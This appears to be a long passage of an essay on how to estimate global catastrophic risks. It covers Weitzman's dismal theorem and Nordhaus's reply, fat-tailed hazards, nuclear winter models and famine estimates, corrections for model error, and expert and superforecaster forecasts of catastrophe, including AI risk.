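3. Now suppose nobody knows *s*, and people have to estimate it from a limited number of observations. They can't rule out that *s* is much larger than it looks. They must average over many normal curves, some narrow and some wide, and the wide ones dominate far from the center. The average of all these curves is a Student-t distribution, which looks like a normal curve in the middle but has a power-law tail.

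4. The difference in the tail is large. With eleven observations, the Student-t has what statisticians call ten degrees of freedom. It gives an outcome at least five units below the center a chance of about 1 in 3,700, compared with 1 in 3.5 million for a normal curve with a standard deviation of one.

5. Multiply the probability of each outcome by its marginal utility. Going from *Y* = −10 to *Y* = −20 on this Student-t makes the outcome about 1,400 times less likely, but if *a* is 2, it makes an extra unit of consumption 485 million times as valuable. The product grows about 350,000-fold, and it keeps growing further out. The average is infinite.

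More observations make the tail thinner, but the average is still infinite. With a hundred degrees of freedom, the product shrinks for a while, then starts to grow again at an even more extreme level of poverty, because an exponential eventually outgrows any power law. A discount rate, which gives less weight to the future, only multiplies the infinite average by a fraction, so it remains infinite. Economists had spent years arguing over discount rates in climate policy, but Weitzman thought uncertainty about the tail could matter more.

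The theorem shows that almost any distribution, not just a normal curve, develops a power-law tail if its spread is unknown. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, credits Michael Schwarz with that result and John Geweke with the observation that a Student-t distribution makes the average infinite. Weitzman combined the two and applied them to climate change.

The theorem depends on Weitzman's assumed prior, in which the probability of large values of *s* falls only as a power law. If there were good grounds to rule out large values, or to think that their probability falls much faster, the average would be finite. Weitzman accepts this but replies that the size of the average would then depend on exactly how fast the probability falls, which nobody knows.

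### Capping the loss

No society would pay an infinite amount, so Weitzman set a minimum level of consumption, below which everyone dies. He chose that level using the "value of a statistical life", which economists estimate from how much money people accept in return for small risks of death. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to accept an added 1 in 10,000 risk of dying, the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

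Such studies give a value of very roughly 100 times a person's annual consumption. Weitzman argued that *V*, the equivalent figure for civilization or for life on Earth, should be much higher. If *a* is 2, the floor is 1 ÷ (1 + *V*) of today's consumption, which is about 1% if *V* is 100 and about 0.1% if *V* is 1,000.

He then considered a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life, with *V* at 1,000. Willingness to pay, the largest share of consumption a society would give up to remove a risk, comes to 83%. The calculation is short. If *q* is the chance of the catastrophe and *w* is the share given up, the society is equally well off paying and not paying when:

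1 ÷ (1 − *w*) = 1 + *qV*

Here *qV* is 0.005 × 1,000 = 5, so people would be willing to live on a sixth of what they consume now. The formula also shows how much depends on *V*:

| Chance of catastrophe | *V* = 100 | *V* = 1,000 | *V* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 33% | 83% | 98% |
| 0.05% | 5% | 33% | 83% |
| 0.005% | 0.5% | 5% | 33% |

A tenfold error in *V* has the same effect as a tenfold error in the probability. Weitzman thought nobody could know *V* to better than about a factor of ten, and perhaps not even that well. Two governments that agreed on a 0.05% risk could therefore disagree about whether to spend 5% of consumption on it or 83%.

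### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who pioneered the economics of climate change, objected that the theorem holds only under narrow conditions. He first made the case in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus, 2009) and developed it in a draft the next year. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, distinguishes three kinds of problem by how much the tail matters:

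- **Tail irrelevance**: rare extremes make little or no difference to the decision.
- **Weak tail dominance**: extremes matter a lot, but the answer settles down as the analyst includes rarer and rarer ones.
- **Strong tail dominance**: the answer never settles down.

His example is a rule about how far from a fault line people must build. Suppose officials plan for the worst earthquake expected in a hundred years and require a distance of 100 meters. They then repeat the analysis for the thousand-year earthquake, the ten-thousand-year one and so on. If the distance stays near 100 meters, the tail is irrelevant. If it rises and levels off, there is weak tail dominance. If it keeps rising without limit, to 200 meters, then 400, then 1,000, there is strong tail dominance and no best rule exists. The dismal theorem describes a problem with strong tail dominance.

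Nordhaus then used a simpler model to show when it arises. Suppose that the probability of very low consumption *c* is proportional to *c*^*k*, where a smaller *k* means a fatter tail. The utility of low consumption, meaning how well off people are, is proportional to −*c*^(1−*a*). Multiplying the two gives a term proportional to *c*^(*k*+1−*a*), and adding this up as *c* approaches zero gives a finite total only if:

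*k* + 2 − *a* > 0

For *k* = 1.5 and *a* = 2.5, the left side is 1, so expected utility is finite. For *k* = 1 and *a* = 3.5, it is −0.5, so expected utility is minus infinity. A fat tail therefore leads to strong tail dominance only if it is fat enough for the degree of risk aversion.

Weitzman's theorem is about marginal utility, which has a slightly stricter condition: *k* + 1 − *a* must be above zero. Nordhaus says that his first example also meets this condition, but the expression equals exactly zero there, so the average marginal utility is infinite. The error doesn't affect his general point, but it shows how easily a small change in the question can turn a finite answer into an infinite one.

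A more important difference is that Nordhaus gave consumption itself a power-law tail, whereas Weitzman gave one to the logarithm of consumption. On Weitzman's logarithmic scale, Nordhaus's tail falls exponentially, so it is much thinner than a Student-t tail. Under Weitzman's distribution, average marginal utility is infinite for any positive *a*. Nordhaus's condition shows that the theorem can fail under another reasonable assumption, but not which assumption is right for climate change.

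Nordhaus also argued that the utility function is unrealistic near zero consumption. Suppose an asteroid might destroy all consumption, and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. A society that followed the theory would pay whether the chance of impact was one in ten billion or one in a number with a million zeros. Real societies accept tiny risks of disaster when preventing them would be ruinously expensive.

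This is a good objection to the theorem without a cap, but a much weaker one to Weitzman's capped version. With *V* at 1,000 and a one in ten billion chance, the formula above gives a willingness to pay of one ten-millionth of consumption, or $10 million if the world consumed $100 trillion a year. That is far too little to pay for the deflection.

He also used 400,000 years of ice-core records to estimate that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the planet by no more than about 12°C. Cutting off the distribution at that temperature removes the infinity. Weitzman had anticipated this kind of reply and argued that capping the temperature estimate doesn't cap the harm, because nobody knows how much damage such extreme warming would do.

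To measure harm, Nordhaus used declines in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Declines of more than about 15% had an exponent of 4.2, and those above 70% had a fatter tail, with an exponent of 2.4. Taking 3 as typical, he concluded that marginal utility would be infinite only if *a* were at least 4, which is more than economists usually observe. (His *k* should be one less than this kind of exponent, so the threshold for *a* should be 3, or about 2.4 for the worst declines, which is fairly close to the value of 2 that Weitzman uses.) The most extreme observations all came from Liberia, which could still trade with other countries and receive aid from them. Neither would be possible if the whole world economy collapsed, so these data are weak evidence about such a collapse.

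### The sensitivity that remains

Weitzman had already answered the first version of the critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (Weitzman, 2009). He agreed that the infinity is easy to remove by capping the loss, cutting off the distribution or changing the utility function. But the result is then a large finite number that depends on where the cap or cutoff is set, and nobody has good evidence about where it belongs. He also pointed out that Nordhaus uses the same kind of utility function in his own climate models. If that function can't be trusted near zero consumption, Nordhaus's results may also depend on a choice that nobody can justify.

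In Nordhaus's terms, capping the loss turns strong tail dominance into weak tail dominance, so a best policy exists again. The table of *V* shows that this policy can still be very hard to find. Weitzman wanted economists to keep doing cost-benefit analysis, to try many assumptions about extremes and to tell governments plainly when the results disagreed. He didn't claim that catastrophe was likely, and he thought the large majority of ordinary cost-benefit problems had thin tails, because they put only a small part of anyone's welfare at risk.

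Another criticism is that the theorem leaves out policy. It shows that people would pay any price for a first tiny, guaranteed transfer to the future, but not that they would give up everything. Once some minimum is guaranteed, a further unit is worth much less, so if someone can buy such a guarantee, the best amount to set aside is less than all of present consumption. Nordhaus adds that if no policy could stop the worst asteroids, they would not affect the choice of policy, however terrible they were.

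Millner accepts the mathematics but doubts that any amount of spending can rule out catastrophe, because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere so long that catastrophe remains possible under a wide range of policies. He assumes instead that spending changes the probability of catastrophe. If the probability density of very high temperatures falls with the square of the temperature, and damage rises with the square, as in Nordhaus's model, expected utility is finite only when the risk-aversion coefficient *a* is below 1.5. If damage rises with the 6.7th power instead, the limit drops to about 1.15. Under these assumptions, the theorem can still affect the choice of policy, even with moderate risk aversion.

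Millner thought the only successful criticisms he reviewed were those of the utility function. A different function, which he considers plausible, gives finite answers that depend much less on the tail. This solves the mathematical problem, but someone still has to decide how bad the end of civilization would be compared with ordinary losses, and they can't determine that from records of past disasters.

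### Fat tails and the catastrophic label

Cirillo and Taleb object to comparing pandemics with car accidents, heart attacks or falls from ladders. They have a point, because last year's deaths from ladder falls are an excellent guide to next year's, while a year with few deaths from epidemics is a very poor guide to the next. A low death toll so far is therefore poor evidence that a fat-tailed hazard isn't catastrophic.

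A hazard's chance of passing a catastrophe threshold depends on how often it produces any large event as well as on how fat its tail is, so a fat tail alone doesn't show that the hazard is catastrophic. For example, one hazard might have a one in a million chance per year of killing at least 1% of humanity and a very fat tail, with an exponent of 0.5. Another might have a 2% chance per year of killing at least 1% and a thinner tail, with an exponent of 2. The first would have about a 1 in 3.2 million chance per year of killing at least 10%, and the second would have a 1 in 5,000 chance, so the hazard with the thinner tail would be over 600 times as likely to pass a 10% threshold.

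Hanson reports that the energy of asteroid impacts follows a fat-tailed power law with an exponent of about 1, yet an asteroid more than 5 kilometers wide hits Earth only about once in 33 million years.

A tail may also end well before the threshold. A hurricane strikes one region, so no storm could directly kill people on every continent. Yet Hanson lists an exponent of 0.58 for hurricane deaths, which would mean that most expected deaths come from storms that kill a large fraction of humanity. The exponent may be accurate for the hurricanes on record but useless for estimating the chance of one that kills 820 million people.

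An analyst can adapt Nordhaus's earthquake test to check whether calling a risk catastrophic depends on the shape of the tail. The analyst recalculates the chance of passing the threshold, rather than a building distance, using several curves that all fit the record. For the historical record of all disasters, the chance of one that kills at least 10% of humanity is about 18% per century whether the curve bends at 10% or at 50%. For one that kills at least half of humanity, the same two curves give 0.8% and 4% per century. Death tolls can't show where the curve bends, so an analyst who uses the higher threshold needs other evidence.

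## Using models and expert forecasts when there is no record

When there are no past cases to count, an analyst can model how a disaster would unfold or ask forecasters for their judgment. Researchers have tried both for nuclear winter, a proposed worldwide cooling in which smoke from cities burned in a nuclear war rises above the rain clouds and blocks sunlight for years. If a nuclear winter did occur, famine could kill far more people than the bombs, many of them in countries that took no part in the war.

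### The first estimates and the 1986 reassessment

In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and four other American scientists published the study that made nuclear winter famous, known as TTAPS after their initials. They calculated that a war with several thousand megatons of explosions could cut sunlight to a few percent of normal and lower land temperatures to between −15°C and −25°C. Even 100 megatons exploded over large cities might cause months of freezing weather in summer.

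The 1983 nuclear winter model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air above land, with no winds, no seasons, and no oceans to keep the continents warm. In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider published results from a three-dimensional model that had all of these, as well as rain that washed out some of the smoke. In their model, summer temperatures in the northern mid-latitudes fell by roughly 5°C to 15°C. The change of model alone had cut the predicted cooling by more than half in three years. Thompson and Schneider thought "nuclear fall" was a better name, and they considered human extinction from the cold extremely unlikely, though a 10°C drop in July would still ruin a harvest.

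Better models can also make a hazard look worse. In 2007 Alan Robock, Brian Toon (who co-wrote the TTAPS paper) and their colleagues returned to the subject with modern climate models. They found that sunlight would heat the soot and lift it higher, so that it stayed up for years instead of months. According to *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025), they concluded that even today's smaller American and Russian arsenals could make the world as cold as it was in the last ice age.

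### Multiplying along a chain

The prediction of a famine caused by nuclear war has seven steps. Countries fight a nuclear war, the explosions start large fires, the fires produce soot, the soot rises too high for rain to wash it out, the planet cools, harvests fail, and people starve. An analyst can estimate the chance of each step, assuming the earlier ones happened, and multiply these chances to get the probability of the famine.

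People often forget that assumption. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal gives the example of the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination at 2% by listing six stages and giving him a 50% chance of surviving each. But a candidate who survives the early stages is probably stronger than he looked, so his chances at the later ones should go up.

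The steps to nuclear winter are linked in a similar way, because a city with more to burn produces more soot and a hotter fire that lifts the soot higher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all target cities are densely built. In those cities, heavy soot and a high rise each have a 90% chance. In the others, each has a 10% chance. Each step then has an average chance of 50%, and multiplying the averages gives a 25% chance of both. The correct figure is 41%, because the two steps tend to occur in the same cities.

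### War, fires and soot

The US Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to review the evidence for each step. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), the resulting report, concludes that uncertainty accumulates along the whole chain and is greatest at its two ends, in the fires and their emissions and in the human response. The report includes no original modeling and does not link particular wars to particular outcomes. Radioactive fallout was outside its remit.

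Researchers can't observe the size of a future nuclear war, so they assume one. The committee proposed four scenarios for future studies, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. It criticized earlier studies that assumed tens of thousands of powerful warheads, more than now exist, and studies that assumed countries would fire their entire arsenals. It thought they would more likely fire about half. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) reports about 9,600 deployable warheads in June 2025.

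Two cities have suffered nuclear attacks. Hiroshima burned in a firestorm, a fire so large that its rising heat pulls in wind from every side, and Nagasaki did not. One firestorm in two attacks is compatible with nuclear attacks causing firestorms anywhere from about 1% to 99% of the time. Analysts therefore also study the firestorms that conventional bombs started in Hamburg and Dresden, along with other large city fires. But the National Academies committee warned that these may be poor guides, because building materials, city layouts and fire codes have changed. The nuclear blast also makes fires harder to predict, since it can blow out flames and can leave smoldering rubble that catches fire later.

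The important ingredient in smoke is black carbon, the dark part that absorbs sunlight. How much a fire produces depends on what burns and how completely. According to the announcement for CISAC's *Drell Lecture 2026* (2026), which Toon gave at Stanford, nobody has measured the composition of smoke from burning buildings. Most estimates are based on other kinds of fire.

### How high the smoke rises

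Rain removes smoke from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but smoke can last for years in the stratosphere above, where there is almost no rain. Whether a nuclear war causes a nuclear winter therefore depends heavily on how much soot reaches the stratosphere, and researchers disagree most about that amount.

In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, a laboratory that designs American nuclear weapons, modeled a war between India and Pakistan with 100 bombs of the size used on Hiroshima. Toon, Robock and their colleagues had estimated that such a war could put 5 million metric tons of soot into the upper atmosphere. The Los Alamos team calculated that the fires would produce a similar amount, nearly 4 million tons. But the results of one of their simulations imply that only about 6% of the soot, or roughly 0.2 million tons, reached the stratosphere. The two groups' estimates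 of how much soot would stay up therefore differ by a factor of about 25.

Robock's group replied that the Los Alamos team had simulated a suburb with too little fuel for a firestorm, and had followed the fire for only 40 minutes, whereas Hiroshima's firestorm lasted two to three hours. In 2019 Reisner's team responded with simulations that used at least four times as much fuel, enough for a firestorm by the usual standard, and still found little soot in the stratosphere. The team said its estimate of soot per bomb was, if anything, higher than the estimate for Hiroshima. The results of a 2020 study from Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, fell between the two. With little fuel the smoke stayed low and rain removed it, but with dense fuel it rose high enough to cool the planet for several years.

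Real fires have been used as evidence on both sides:

- In 1991 Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait. Sagan warned that the smoke might disrupt the Asian monsoon, but it didn't. Andreev (2026), in *Fears Are Confirmed*, an article for the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, reports that the smoke blocked most of the sunlight locally but stayed below about 6 kilometers and soon washed out.
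- In 2017 smoke from Canadian forest fires reached the stratosphere, and the sun's heat then lifted it from about 12 kilometers to 23 within two months. This is the self-lofting that Robock's models need. But according to Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, researchers who simulated the smoke also found that ozone breaks it down, so models that leave this out will keep smoke in the air too long.
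- In August 2026 a research aircraft sampled wildfire smoke at about 12 kilometers, as NASA reports. Forecast models seldom include data from that height.

The causal test for a reference class helps here. Burning oil wells are scattered points of heat in dry desert air. A forest fire covers a continuous area, and the moisture it lifts condenses into a storm cloud, releasing more heat that drives the smoke upward. A burning city is probably more like the forest fire in that respect. But its fuel is very different, and the National Academies committee noted that most models of rising plumes still can't represent moisture and clouds properly.

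The closest comparison is Hiroshima itself, and in 2026 a team led by the atmospheric scientist David Romps found a new way to estimate how high its smoke rose. Starr (2026), in *2 Words in an Overlooked Flight Log Reveal a Chilling Detail*, explains that the navigator of the *Enola Gay* wrote "CLOUD GONE" in his log 97 minutes after the explosion, when the plane was about 750 kilometers away at an altitude of 7.4 kilometers. A military memo attributed the cloud's disappearance to haze rather than the Earth's curvature, so its top must still have been above the horizon. The horizon is only about 330 kilometers away from that altitude, so the cloud, more than 400 kilometers beyond it, must have been very tall. After allowing for the bending of light and errors in the plane's position, the team concluded with 95% confidence that the smoke rose at least 11.3 kilometers.

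This is evidence against the idea that smoke from a burning city always stays low. It doesn't settle the dispute, because the calculated minimum height is below the stratosphere, which starts at around 15 kilometers over Japan in August. The soot may have risen higher than the minimum, or sunlight may have to lift it the rest of the way before rain removes it. The calculation also depends on the memo being right about the haze.

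Ross points out that scientists at universities and civilian agencies mostly predict severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories mostly doubt it. He argues that the laboratories benefit from a policy that severe cooling would undermine, since a country that launched a successful first strike could starve afterward. That is a reason to check the laboratories' assumptions carefully, but people who want disarmament have an interest in the opposite answer. Since neither motive affects how high smoke rises, it would be better for both groups to run their models on the same fires and compare the results, as the National Academies committee recommended. A United Nations panel is due to publish an assessment in 2027.

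### Cooling, harvests and famine

If a lot of soot reaches the stratosphere, nearly everyone agrees that the world will cool. Volcanic eruptions are the usual comparison. The 1815 eruption of Tambora, in what is now Indonesia, cooled the world by less than 1°C on average, and harvests failed in parts of Europe and North America the next summer. This is good evidence that a small global cooling can do serious local harm. It is weaker evidence about how long a nuclear winter would last, because volcanic droplets mostly reflect sunlight and fall out within a few years, whereas soot absorbs sunlight, warms the air around it and rises, so it can stay up longer.

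Toon also compares nuclear winter with the asteroid impact 66 million years ago, which wiped out about 75% of known species. According to CISAC's summary of his lecture, the impact was physically similar but more extreme. It is therefore evidence that darkness and cold can cause mass extinction, but it can't show how much soot a war would produce.

Soot would also damage the ozone layer by heating the stratosphere. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* covers the 15 years after a war that puts 150 million tons of black carbon into the atmosphere. At the worst point, global ozone falls by about 75%. The soot shades the ground at first, so people and crops face the most dangerous ultraviolet light later, as the sky clears.

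To estimate harvests, researchers have to use crop models built mainly to study gradual warming. The National Academies committee warned that researchers can't simply run these models in reverse, because the cooling would be sudden and leave little time to adapt.

The best-known estimate of famine deaths comes from Lili Xia and colleagues, including Robock and Toon, who published it in *Nature Food* in 2022. They fed six amounts of soot into models of climate, crops and fisheries, and calculated how many people the remaining food could support:

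| Soot in the stratosphere (million tons) | Assumed war | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 bombs, India and Pakistan | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 bombs, India and Pakistan | 52 million | 926 million |
| 47 | 500 larger bombs, India and Pakistan | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 warheads, United States and Russia and their allies | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

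These figures assume that international trade stops and that people eat half of the grain they now feed to livestock. They also make the optimistic assumption that each country shares its food to keep as many people alive as possible, and the pessimistic assumption that farmers don't switch to hardier crops and nobody develops new foods. The largest war modeled uses more than twice as many warheads as the largest of the National Academies' scenarios.

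With a threshold of 10% of humanity, about 820 million people, the second-smallest war in the table is the first to count as a catastrophe, which puts the dividing line somewhere between 5 and 16 million tons of soot. If the Los Alamos team is right that only about 6% of the soot gets high enough, even several hundred burning cities might not reach that line. So whether a regional nuclear war counts as a global catastrophe depends mostly on how high the smoke rises, which we can't learn from the death tolls of past wars.

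### Allowing for mistakes in the model

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), gave a formula for Bostrom's point that a risk estimate must allow for its own errors. They were writing partly about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might create a dangerous black hole. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the statement that the argument or model is sound. Then:

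P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not *A*) × P(not *A*)

In the earlier example, a model put a risk at one in a billion and had a one in a thousand chance of being wrong. If the risk is one in a thousand when the model is wrong, the calculation is:

(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the model's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Cutting the model's estimate tenfold, to one in ten billion, would hardly change the total. An independent argument that the disaster can't happen would lower it much more.

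Experts do make this kind of mistake. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release about 6 megatons of energy. It released 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not react.

The total depends heavily on the risk that remains if the model is wrong. If that risk is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total is only about two in a billion. Someone who doubts a model still has to ask how often such events happen, because a fairly large number chosen out of humility can greatly exaggerate the risk. titotal describes an imaginary man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and therefore gives Yellowstone a 5% chance of a huge eruption in the next 50 years. That is 700 times the best scientific estimate, which is about 1 in 14,000.

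Allowing for error can also lower an estimate. Suppose one model gives an 80% chance that a particular war would starve a tenth of humanity, and another gives 1%. An analyst who puts 30% confidence in the first and 70% in the second should estimate the chance at about 25%. The two groups studying nuclear winter would choose very different weights, and a third party has no agreed way to choose between them.

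### Decisions under deep uncertainty

When experts can't agree on the weights, an analyst can report the range from 1% to 80% and leave out the average. This is more honest, but someone still has to decide what to do. It can help to work out how likely the disaster would have to be for a policy to be worth its cost.

Suppose a program to store food and develop cold-tolerant crops would cost $1 billion a year and save 100 million lives in a nuclear winter. If a government values each life at $1 million, the program is worth funding if the chance of a nuclear winter is above 1 in 100,000 per year. Suppose also that estimates of the chance of war run from 0.1% to 1% a year. Multiplying these by the range of 1% to 80% for the famine gives a yearly chance of nuclear winter between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 125. The program breaks even at the lowest estimate, so the government can go ahead without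 deciding who is right about smoke.

If the program cost $100 billion a year, it would be worth having only when the chance was above 1 in 1,000. That figure falls inside the range, so the dispute about smoke now matters, and paying for research on burning buildings could be a better use of the next few million dollars than either building the program or rejecting it. (All of these numbers are invented. In reality, CISAC's summary of Toon's lecture says, no US federal agency has a research program on the subject.)

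Policy analysts call this approach robust decision making. They test each policy in many models and scenarios to find the conditions under which it fails. They prefer a policy that does acceptably well in nearly every case to one that does best under a single forecast. Under a related rule, minimax regret, they measure how far each policy falls short of the best choice for each scenario, then choose the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest.

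These methods still depend on which scenarios people include. If the list includes a model in which nuclear winter is impossible, no expensive program helps in every scenario. If it includes a far-fetched disaster and the rule is to prepare for the worst, that disaster determines the decision. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the committee wanted researchers to spend less effort on extreme cases and more on the "realm of possible outcomes". That is sensible for smoke, because the 10% threshold falls among the medium-sized wars. But with a fat-tailed hazard, an analyst who leaves out the extremes may miss most of the expected deaths.

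### The forecasting tournament

Asking people for forecasts takes less work than building models, and forecasters can weigh considerations that no model includes. Beard and colleagues recommended that researchers on existential risk make more use of structured methods for collecting forecasts, such as the Delphi technique, in which experts give estimates, see each other's reasons and then revise their estimates. They also complained that researchers keep citing poorly made estimates when better ones exist.

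The largest exercise of this kind is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It included 89 superforecasters, whose forecasts on short-range questions had proved unusually accurate, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, biology, climate or existential risk in general. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and then in mixed teams. The organizers offered prizes for accuracy and for persuading others.

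A catastrophe, as before, meant the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. Because the organizers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, they also used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting the forecasts of other skilled participants. The idea is that the best way to predict what careful people will conclude is to think carefully about the question.

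These were the median estimates of the chance by 2100:

| Cause | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| AI | 2.1% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

Which hazard the superforecasters considered worse depends on the death toll used as the threshold. They thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was five times as likely to cause extinction. They expected roughly one in six AI catastrophes to kill nearly everyone, compared with one in 54 nuclear catastrophes.

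The historical record gives a rough check on the totals. Disasters that killed 10% of humanity have happened at a rate of 0.1% a year by direct count, or 0.2% by Steinhardt's fitted curve. Over the 78 years to 2100, those rates imply a chance of about 7.5% or 14.5%. The superforecasters' 9% falls between these figures, and the experts' 20% is somewhat above them. Neither total looks absurd, but the record is little help in checking the individual rows, because it contains no nuclear wars between great powers, engineered pandemics or AI disasters.

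A single percentage also doesn't show the steps behind it. A 4% chance of nuclear catastrophe could mean a 40% chance of a large war and a 10% chance that it kills a tenth of humanity, or a 5% chance of war and an 80% chance that it kills that many. New evidence about smoke from Hiroshima should matter a lot to the forecaster who gave 10% and much less to the one who gave 80%. If forecasters publish estimates for each step, readers can update each one.

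### Why so few people changed their minds

The participants had months to argue and could earn money by persuading each other. Yet the organizers concluded that "few minds were changed", even among the most active participants, according to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Estimates also varied widely within each group. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates for the probability of extinction from AI ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

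Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a sign that there was little evidence to learn from, so people kept the beliefs they came with. The institute tested that idea in a follow-up published in 2024. It brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who were not, and asked them to find out why they disagreed. After about eight weeks, the worried group's median chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' from 0.1% to 0.12%. The groups also looked for events before 2030 that would narrow the gap between their forecasts. They expected the best one they found, a test showing that AI systems could copy themselves and gather resources on their own, to close only about 5% of it.

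By the end, the two groups understood each other's arguments but still disagreed about priors and reference classes. They differed on how quickly the world usually changes and how much weight an argument deserves when nothing like its conclusion has ever happened.

In a separate survey of the public, answers depended heavily on how the institute asked the question. According to the institute's account, which titotal quotes, 912 college graduates gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 when they answered in percentages. In a follow-up, the institute told them the odds of some rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked them to fill in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. The result shows that most of these people had no stable number in mind, but not whether the new format or the examples had the larger effect, because the institute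 introduced both at once. Trained forecasters may give more stable answers, but their published figures also came from a question that asked for percentages.

In 2024 the institute published a separate study of nuclear risk. The median nuclear expert gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. These figures aren't comparable with the tournament's 8% and 4%, because the number of deaths and the deadline are different. But in both studies, experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters.

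### How the short-range forecasts turned out

The tournament also included questions about the next few years, and in September 2025 the institute compared the answers with what had happened. Overall, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, so the results gave no clear reason to trust one group over the other.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. The institute checked their forecasts for three standard tests of AI models and for whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. On average, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a 9.7% chance, and the experts 24.6%. For the gold medal, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, expecting cheaper green hydrogen and more carbon capture than there turned out to be.

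Superforecasters probably should expect powerful AI sooner than they did in 2022, but that doesn't mean they also put the risk from AI too low. The risk also depends on whether people can control such systems, which the short-range questions didn't test. The institute found no link between how accurately participants predicted the next three years and how worried they were about long-range risk.

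The median forecast of a group was more accurate than the forecasts of most of its members. Individual errors partly cancel in the median, so using it helps much less when everybody makes the same mistake, as forecasters did about AI.

### Whether a track record can expose exaggerated risks

Narayanan and Kapoor, who also argue that AI has no suitable reference class, think we could never use track records to decide whom to believe about extinction. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, answering many questions with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always gives the true probability. G does the same, but answers 1% whenever the true probability is lower. G therefore overstates the probability of every event below 1%, sometimes by a factor of thousands.

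They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that F has the better logarithmic score, which is based on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. It would take about a trillion with the Brier score, which uses the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. They conclude that nobody could ever detect G's bias.

These huge numbers come from assuming that F and G answer different questions. Most of the variation in a score comes from luck in which events occur, and when F and G face different events, that luck is much larger than the tiny difference in their skill. But people in a tournament usually answer the same questions. F and G then get identical scores on every question except the 1% on which they disagree, so the luck on the other 99% cancels out.

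The new number is easy to work out. Call G's floor *e*, which is 0.01 here. For the logarithmic score:

1. F and G differ only when the true probability is below *e*, which happens on a fraction *e* of the questions.
2. On those questions F's average advantage is about *e* ÷ 4. Spread over all the questions, it is *e*² ÷ 4, or 0.000025.
3. The variance of the difference between their scores is also about *e*² ÷ 4. Nearly all of it comes from the rare occasions when an unlikely event happens and G, who gave it a higher probability, gains on F.
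4. To be 95% sure that F is ahead after *N* questions, F's expected lead must be 1.645 standard deviations. This requires *N* = 1.645² × variance ÷ advantage², which is about 2.7 × 4 ÷ *e*², or roughly 110,000.

The same reasoning gives about 80,000 questions for the Brier score. These numbers are so large because 99% of the questions are useless for the purpose. If the organizers asked only about events with a true chance below 1%, about 1,100 questions would be enough for the logarithmic score and 800 for the Brier score.

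| Score | Different questions | Same questions | Same questions, unlikely events only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | About 100 million | About 110,000 | About 1,100 |
| Brier | About a trillion | About 80,000 | About 800 |

Larger exaggerations are easier to detect. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1% chance, another gives each a one-in-a-million chance, and none of them happens. If the first forecaster were right, the chance of none happening would have been only 5%. But distinguishing a probability of one in 100,000 from one in a million would take about 300,000 such events, so Narayanan and Kapoor's pessimism is justified when probabilities are small enough.

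They also argue that scoring rules push estimates upward. Under the logarithmic score, anyone who gives a probability of zero to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so they think an unsure forecaster will choose the high end of their range. As they say in a footnote, however, a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the average. If a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million, the average is about 0.5%. This is close to the top of the range, but it isn't biased, because it comes from the same calculation as the model-error formula and is the number a person should use when betting on the event.

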